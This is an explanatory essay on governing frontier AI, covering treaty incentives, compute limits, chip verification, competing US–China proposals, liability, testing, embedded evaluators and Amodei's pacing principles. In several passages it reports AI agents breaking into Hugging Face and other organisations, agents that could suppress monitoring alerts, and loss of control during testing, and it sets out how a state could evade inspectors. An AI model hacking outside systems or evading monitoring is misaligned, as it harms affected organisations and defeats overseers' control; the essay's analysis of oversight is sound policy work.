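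Joining the agreement leaves a state 1.5 worse off, however many others have already joined, because it gives up 2.5 and gets back 1. Penalizing states that stay out by more than 1.5 therefore makes joining worthwhile.

The penalty works only if enough members impose it, though. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and each member's refusal lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.3. Three members can impose a penalty of only 0.9, but six can impose 1.8, which is enough to make everyone else want to join. A treaty like this needs a clause that delays its start until enough states have signed.

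### How the Montreal Protocol did it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stop selling to them.

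In 1990 the members added a fund through which rich countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. China and India joined the agreement within two years, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. In the model, the trade ban is the penalty for staying out, and the fund reduces the 2.5 that a state spends to join. If the fund paid 1.6 of that, the state would spend 0.9 to get back 1 and would join even without a penalty.

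AI is a harder case for several reasons:

- Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. A country that wants the most capable AI has no substitute for it.
- Scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in one of them, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace.
- A small country that kept using CFCs did a small amount of damage. One state that builds an uncontrollable AI could undo everyone else's restraint.
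- Trade bans work best against countries that need the members more than the members need them. Neither the United States nor China fits that description.

An AI agreement would also have one advantage, since only a few companies can make the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would deny AI chips to countries that don't join. Middle powers could also apply pressure by making access to their markets conditional, an option that *Treaty-Following AI* raises.

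The payoffs may also differ from those of nuclear weapons. A MIRI researcher points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owner. Leaders who believe this mainly need reassurance that others will hold back too, but the penalty will still be needed to deter those who don't.

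### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators tend to set limits on things they can measure. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty could limit at least four things, each requiring a different kind of measurement.

| Limit | Example | What inspectors must measure | How an unforeseen ability escapes |
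|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Which chips ran, for how long and on what | Better methods get more from the same computing |
| Tested abilities | A ceiling on a capability index | The most a model can do | Nobody has written a test for it |
| Dangerous uses | No help with biological weapons | What people ask models to do | The treaty's list doesn't include it |
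| Speed of recursive self-improvement | AI research may use only models that are at least nine months old | Which work counts as AI research | People, or older models, find the breakthrough |

As his third step, Amodei wants an agreement with China that would combine several of these. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the agreement would ban certain dangerous uses, require tests before release, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and let the two countries pause development together if the risks became too high.

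Computing power is the easiest of the four to count. By the rough rule of six operations per parameter per training token, training Chinchilla in 2022 took about 6 × 10²³ operations, which would fall under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took three times the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

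A fixed limit on computing would allow more capable models over time, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit three years from now would be as capable as one that takes 27 times the limit today. The computing needed can also drop suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

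A limit on tested abilities avoids this problem, but inspectors can apply it only after the model exists, and only to abilities that somebody thought to test. A limit on each agent's hacking skill would not have covered hundreds of agents organising an attack together.

The other two limits require inspectors to judge what people and models are doing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes the nine-month rule in the table. The rule would slow progress most if AI were greatly speeding up research. A government that doubts AI is having that effect would expect to give up little by agreeing, which makes the rule easier to negotiate than most. But auditors would have to decide whether an AI model that fixes a bug in a company's software is doing AI research.

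The same proposal includes a rule that would avoid some of these judgements. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project is really about safety, because a company that used the published share to improve its models would be giving the results to its rivals. AI Futures Project designed these rules for the United States but considers them promising for an international agreement.

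### From counting chips to checking what they run

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as a party's ability to attest to another party's actions. Verifying compliance with a limit on computing starts with finding the chips.

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025). Countries would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as broken.

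Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 of these chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

Next, inspectors have to make sure that the chips stay where they are. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could start at once if governments let them visit data centres, count chips and install cameras. But a camera cannot show whether a chip is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model.

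One way to tell whether chips are training a model or running a finished one relies on how much they communicate. In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange large updates to the model. Chips that run a finished model mostly send out text, which is very little data. Inspectors could remove the fast cables between racks of chips and cap the speed of the remaining connections. At 10 megabytes per second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. However, developers have found ways to train with much less communication, and nobody has published good evidence on how well these work at the scale of a frontier model.

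Inspectors could also record a random sample of the chips' inputs and outputs, then run the declared model on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same outputs. Even if they check only one output in a thousand, someone who fakes 5,000 outputs has less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

Replay requires a machine that both the inspectors and the company trust. If the inspectors own it, the company has to load its trade secrets and its customers' conversations onto their machine, but if the company owns it, the inspectors can't be sure what it ran. A zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, would solve this problem, but today it takes vastly more computing than the calculation itself.

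Limits on research need another kind of check, because a better training method can begin as an idea in someone's head. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number may not stay small if AI does more of the research.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
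|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity use, sales records | Where the large data centres are | Exists |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | That declared chips stay in place | Could start as soon as governments allow it |
| Slower connections between racks | That large-scale training would be very slow | Simple to build, but nobody knows how much it slows the best low-communication methods |
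| Replay of sampled work | That chips ran the declared model | Research and early prototypes |
| Controls built into chips | Where a chip is and what it may do | Two to five years away if they have to resist a capable state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That the work was allowed, without revealing it | Too expensive for routine use |

The missing pieces are probably the most important, since a treaty can't enforce a limit on training if inspectors can only count chips. The think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre and places to test the hardware. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than time. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1% to 1%.

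Even perfect monitoring of data centres would not check how AI is used in mobile devices such as weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states would face severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in such devices.

### Three proposals compared

Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing. The governments agreed on a communication channel but not on any limits, so the proposals below all go far beyond anything under negotiation.

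MIRI's draft aims to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict it. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) makes a much shorter proposal about what each country would give the other.

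| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | LawAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits** | No training above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²², and a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence | A pause in training, then a ceiling on abilities that both countries raise together | A ban on recursive self-improvement |
| **Checks** | Registered chips, American and Chinese inspectors on site, interviews with researchers | Audited data centres, published research methods | Not worked out |
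| **Penalties** | No AI chips for outsiders; sanctions and, if needed, sabotage | Each side can make the other lose its new data centres | Not stated, though the US could presumably cut off chips again |
| **Who decides** | A council of the US and China, each with a veto, above a technical body | Each country regulates its own companies, and leaders bargain over disputes | Not worked out |
| **How rules change** | The technical body can act at once for 30 days, after which the council must agree | Case by case | Not worked out |

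LawAI's proposal has little detail on enforcement, but it best explains why China would sign. Under American chip controls, China's one good chance of catching up is to use AI to find better training methods. A ban on recursive self-improvement would remove that chance, so China would be worse off under the agreement if the chip controls stayed in place. LawAI therefore wants the United States to offer equal access to the world's chips in return for the ban, much as Cold War treaties gave both sides roughly equal arsenals. LawAI would keep the controls until such a deal is made, because they are what the United States has to trade.

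Giving China equal access to chips would be a major concession for the United States, since Chinese models might then take the lead. The United States could reduce that risk by releasing the chips in instalments and stopping if inspectors found a violation. The threat of a cutoff would also give the agreement the penalty it otherwise lacks, at least until China had stockpiled enough chips or learned to make its own.

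Some experts doubt that any offer would persuade China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by a former American arms control official, rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that China may not think it needs an agreement, because it is perhaps eight months behind in AI and ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. A member of the Plan A team replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but it leaves only a short period in which both countries want one.

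#### How each plan would settle a dispute

In Plan A's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. The method would be very valuable, but tests before release would not show what a model might learn later. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

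The same critic objected that agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. The Plan A team member replied that the group had debated how much structure to include, that it would welcome a better design, and that even loose rules would be better than none.

The outcome would be more predictable under MIRI's draft. Monitored training runs may use only methods on an approved list, so the new method would stay banned until the technical body added it, and either country could veto the addition. This rule would delay some useful ideas for years, but keeping a dangerous one out would not require threats.

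#### Data centres as hostages

*A Short Summary of AI 2040* explains that, under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could quickly seize the other's data centres, so each would destroy the chips in its own first. This penalty would prevent either side from leaving the agreement and racing ahead with the computing power it had built up.

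The arrangement resembles nuclear deterrence, but its trigger is less obvious. Radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence that an AI project has become dangerous may come from experts who disagree. A country that depended less on AI might also end the agreement on purpose, because its rival would lose more. Friedman argues more broadly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology and relative power change.

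If the destruction failed, the world would be worse off than if nobody had built the extra data centres, because the race would restart with far more computing power. MIRI's draft avoids some of this danger by not encouraging a build-up, but it leaves existing chips in place, so a state that openly broke the agreement could still develop AI quickly.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

Critics of such agreements ask what happens if a state hides some of its chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had the equivalent of ten million H100s, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000. If the country could connect these without anyone noticing, they could carry out a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about two hours, and one a thousand times larger in about eleven weeks,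 at the speeds MIRI's draft assumes.

Inspectors could not reliably stop a determined state from breaking the limit, but they could stop it from keeping up with frontier AI projects that use far more computing, and Plan A relies on this. Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The estimate assumes that the project does not start from a stolen capable model, which is one reason Plan A would ban companies from publishing the parameters of new frontier models.

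Under MIRI's draft, developers who comply can't advance the frontier of AI, so a secret project doesn't have to keep pace with them. The draft therefore depends more heavily on spies and whistleblowers.

Improvements in training efficiency are a more serious problem in the long run. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could escape registration, would need about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency keeps improving threefold each year, then in two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. If AI doubled the pace of this research, efficiency would improve ninefold each year, and the cluster would need nine days.

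MIRI proposes restricting the research itself. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because inspectors would otherwise end up monitoring home computers. Plan A treats the agreement as temporary. In the mid-2030s, development would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and that AI would then be used, under safeguards, to help make more powerful AI safe.

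Ordinary phones and computers are not yet a practical way to evade limits on training frontier models. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that training one such model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. The largest successful training run across scattered sites reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

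### Concentrated power and lost benefits

An agreement strict enough to work would give governments a lot of power. A critic of Plan A points out that inspectors would have physical access to most of the information that passes through AI systems, at a time when businesses, engineers and politicians would be using AI for nearly everything. Under Plan A, some consumer use would stay private, but a government could remove that protection and keep the rest of the plan.

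Alexander compares the rules for chips to those for prescription drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and be inspected, but most people don't notice. He thinks the chip industry would go from being about as regulated as the average American industry to being one of the most tightly regulated. He notes that the Trump administration introduced several similar chip rules in January 2026 with little public protest.

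The comparison with drug regulation works well for checks on factories and sales, but checks on what chips run could expose people's private messages, which drug inspectors don't read. The privacy objection therefore applies mainly to checks on what chips run, and methods that prove compliance without revealing content would answer it better than any comparison. Alexander himself worries that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on open models, without the parts that spread it.

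Supporters also argue that having no agreement would be worse. Scher and colleagues expect that, without one, between one and ten people would end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of public control, but it is not clear that people in other countries would be better off if two governments had a veto over everyone else's AI.

The other large drawback is losing the benefits of better AI. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars. But its limit on training would presumably have ruled out the models that solved famous mathematical problems this autumn, and it might also delay treatments for diseases. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably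 reject the draft.

Plan A gives up less because its ceiling keeps rising. It predicts that AI will transform the economy even at the slower pace. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds his own reason not to wait too long: better AI might reduce other dangers, including pandemics and nuclear war.

### Writing a treaty for a danger nobody has measured

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, because it required countries only to halve their use of CFCs. By 1992 its members had agreed that rich countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. They could move this fast because the treaty lets members vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already lists, and the result binds all of them, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Panels of scientists review the evidence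 at least every four years.

An AI treaty could copy this division, with permanent duties in the main text and numbers in annexes that are easier to change. But four years between reviews would be far too long. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the computing limit or widen the list of restricted research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

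Either country can therefore restore the looser rule by doing nothing. The opposite default would keep an emergency change in force until both agreed to lift it. That would protect better against a new danger, but a country that was behind could use it to hold back the leader indefinitely. A compromise might be to keep the change for six months and require the country that wants to end it to explain why to an independent panel.

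Some changes could be automatic. If training gets three times more efficient each year, the treaty could divide its limits by three each year unless the council voted otherwise. After two years, the monitoring threshold would fall from 10²² operations to about 10²¹, which 16 H100s can reach in less than a day. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of small projects, so the treaty could not keep lowering its limits this way for long.

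A schedule can't cover an ability that nobody foresaw, so the treaty also needs a way to react to surprises. The technical body MIRI proposes could halt a training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. A duty to report incidents would give it more evidence. For example, the agents' message boards at OpenAI were a warning sign that no limit on computing would have revealed.

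States may hesitate to join an agreement that others can tighten later. A right to withdraw would make them more willing to sign, but it would also make the agreement easier to abandon. Arms control treaties often end for reasons unrelated to the weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine and expired in 2026. MIRI suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions it proposes, such as several years of success in making AI safe, so that members at least know what they are waiting for.

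Neither of the two detailed proposals puts an international AI agency in charge of checking and enforcement, though many people imagine one similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. MIRI's technical body would coordinate inspections and maintain the rules, but the United States and China would also check each other directly, because neither would rely on an agency's findings alone for its security. Plan A has no global regulator.

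An international agency would probably be most useful to countries that lack the intelligence services to check compliance themselves. It could carry out inspections on their behalf and share the benefits of permitted AI with them. It could also include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

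An AI agency would have to achieve much more than the nuclear agency has. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. Most experts still consider the system a success, because they had expected many more nuclear states. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI agency with the same record would have failed.

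## National laws and institutions that change incentives

Each government would have to make its own companies comply with any treaty, and it can act before one exists. It can make a company pay for harm, have outsiders test or monitor it, or require it to report what goes wrong. A company's owners can also bind themselves to limits that no law requires. These measures affect different people and depend on different information.

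| Instrument | Whose payoff it changes | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The company's, and its insurer's if it has one | The harm, and who caused it |
| Testing before release | The company's, because a failed test delays its income | How the model behaves in tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Managers', because they can hide less | Internal records, models and staff |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | The company's and its employees' | Mishaps that someone inside has noticed |
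| Ownership rules | Directors' and executives' | Nothing from outside |
| Waiting periods and computing limits | Every frontier company's at once | What the companies' chips are doing |

### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

Liability doesn't require lawmakers to list the dangers in advance, because a court examines the harm after it happens. But in an ordinary negligence case, a company usually pays only for kinds of harm it could reasonably have foreseen. Strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, covers more of the harms they couldn't reasonably have foreseen.

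Neither works well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause $5 trillion of harm. It could pay only a fifth of that. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point saves society $50 billion on average but saves the company only $10 billion, so the company won't spend more than $10 billion on it. A precaution that shrinks the disaster from $5 trillion to $2 trillion saves the company nothing, because it goes bankrupt either way.

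One proposed answer is compulsory insurance. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to improve before anything goes wrong. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. But $16 billion is 0.3% of $5 trillion. Insurers also price risks from past claims, and may exclude an unfamiliar danger from the policy.

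The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another answer in 2024, charging companies extra for near misses. Suppose a company's practices carry a 10% yearly chance of a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of the $5 trillion disaster. The $4 trillion it could never pay amounts to an average of $4 billion a year. If a court added $40 billion to the damages for each minor accident, the company would face that average cost before the disaster, while it could still pay. But the court would have to estimate the 0.1%, and if its estimate were ten times too high, the added damages would be too. The method also doesn't help if no smaller accident precedes the disaster.

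#### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights that a whole community shares.

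The law's civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents, the two defendants would owe $3.5 million, which is trivial for a company seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Counting each misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Probably more important, it wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would work much like regulation but bind only one company.

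*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. The exact event surprised nearly everyone, but OpenAI had several warnings that its agents were misbehaving. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the reply from OpenAI's spokesperson that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified. That is partly fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations, but carelessness can still cause a problem that the whole industry shares.

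Companies would like new safety laws to shield them from such suits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues against this in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. He thinks that companies that comply with every regulation should still pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but that liability alone will not ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Testing before release

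A regulator can act before harm occurs. In his June essay, Amodei proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Any AI model above a threshold of computing power would be tested in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that run them. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

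AI testing is less mature than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specified how state laws would be overridden in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and testing bodies that the rest of it depends on, most of which do not exist yet.

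Aviation also shows what can go wrong when a company helps to certify its own product. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

A private tester that depends on the company for its next contract has a similar problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. An AI law could copy all three changes fairly cheaply.

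Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four areas so that officials could not use it to punish companies they dislike, but then a model with a dangerous ability outside those areas could not be blocked. His broader November wording would let the government block a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", and block internal training and use as well as commercial release. This wording would have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing, but it gives officials much more discretion.

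### Examiners inside the company

Tests show how a model behaves at the time of testing. An embedded evaluator can also find out whether the company ignored an earlier warning. Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

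Amodei compares the idea to bank supervision. Government examiners work with the largest American banks all year. They read internal documents, question staff, give the bank a confidential rating and tell it what to fix. If the bank doesn't comply, regulators can fine it or restrict its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its controls, and kept the limit until 2025. This is close to what advocates of pacing want for AI, since the bank could keep serving customers but could not expand until it was safer.

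In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objects that examiners matter to banks only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that METR, the evaluator Amodei has in mind, has no such power. This is a strong objection to the present arrangement, in which Anthropic has let evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably send them away. The November proposal would answer it by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators and allowing the government to act on what they found.

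To be useful, evaluators probably need at least four things:

- **The models**, including unreleased ones, with safeguards switched off where necessary.
- **Original records.** Boone reports that OpenAI found agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts, so a summary from the monitoring system may not be enough.
- **Computing accounts**, which show how much of the company's hardware goes into making models more capable.
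- **Freedom to speak.** Evaluators who find an urgent danger must be able to tell the government without the company's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, though it did not.

With this access, evaluators can investigate anything that looks odd, whether or not a law mentions it. But they may grow close to the people they examine. After the 2008 crisis, a review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned of its own supervision found that examiners had been too deferential to banks. Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023.

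Bank regulators rotate their examiners every few years, and American law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator. These rules would be harder to apply to AI, because few people have the skills to examine AI companies, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at those companies or might later work there.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

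The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of these categories. Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the attack better.

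California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and model deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that break into another company without hurting anyone may fall outside both definitions, so the law covers harmful accidents much better than warning signs.

A reporting duty also can't cover what a company hasn't noticed. Anthropic found its own break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. And companies don't publish everything they find. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

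Pilots have an incentive to report near misses. They can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty if the mistake was not deliberate. An AI law could do the same for companies and add a reporting category for any behaviour the developer did not expect, so that reports would not be limited to incidents someone had listed in advance.

Heavy damages for near misses discourage companies from reporting them. If each near miss cost a company $40 billion in damages, the company would have a strong incentive not to notice it. If only one hidden incident in five came to light, the penalty for hiding one would have to exceed $200 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice. It is probably more realistic to keep the penalty for a promptly reported near miss low and to punish concealment severely.

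Employees can disclose information that a company hides, but the law protects some of them better than others. SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team, or a contractor, may have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI employees is legal. European rules cover more people, including contractors and job applicants, and have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

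### Who can overrule the investors

Shareholders at most companies can replace directors if a delay costs too much. Anthropic's owners have limited this power, as Fortune describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can give away their other shares without losing that vote, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

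Public shareholders therefore can't remove the board for delaying a model, but they keep some influence because they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. So far investors have not punished caution. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the next model, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay too short to matter.

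The structure lets Anthropic's leaders put safety first but does not require them to, and the founders could use the same votes to race competitors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. State law requires it to weigh the public interest against profit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The trust's powers have no end date, but amendments can change them.

Legal control can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the legal power to do. He was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A board can use its powers to respond to a danger that no law mentions, but those powers may not help much if it loses the support of employees.

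### Amodei's five principles

None of these instruments directly limits how fast AI improves. Amodei's second essay asks Congress for that too. Amodei names five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and the government can block them.
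3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them, with access roughly like an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period has passed, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen it.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Capabilities may advance only as safety does. Amodei prefers blocking models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security to capping the computing that companies spend on research.

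The waiting period is the most original of these. Suppose each model takes 90 days to build and can't be built without the previous one. A 60-day wait makes each generation take 150 days, or 67% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait makes a generation take 80 days, four times as long as it would without the wait. So the rule restrains companies most when AI research is moving fastest, and nobody has to predict when that will be. Companies would have an incentive to avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who decides what counts as significant.

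In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where he works. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks |
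| Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model | 2 to 3 days |

The last figure is tiny because research continues while the training run is delayed, though Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic has taken other steps that the table leaves out. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, to safety and security. These steps may slow the company more than the delayed training run does.

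The principles assume that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks good engineering and moderate caution solve most problems with today's models but may not be enough for much more capable ones. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China.

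Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree less about state laws. Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz would let Congress override states only on ordinary matters such as content labelling.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project offered four options for US regulation, which the government could adopt roughly in order of difficulty:

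1. **A temporary pause.** Companies spend all their computing on serving customers, which leaves none for training.
2. **Shares of computing.** These are the 70% minimum for customers and the 25% minimum for published safety research.
3. **Old models only.** This is the nine-month rule for AI research. The government would choose it or the second option, not both.
4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors with employee-level access estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company must stay below a maximum.

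The group's example of a maximum risk is about a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. With three companies, the total chance would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group calls this level enormously high. It proposes this maximum only because it estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed, and doubts that the United States could do much better alone.

A limit on risk rewards safety rather than slowness, because a company could earn permission to continue by choosing a less efficient but safer design. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz was most interested in this option, although he thought it harder to carry out. He also liked the second option but saw obvious problems in defining what counts as safety work. The duty to publish is meant to avoid those problems.

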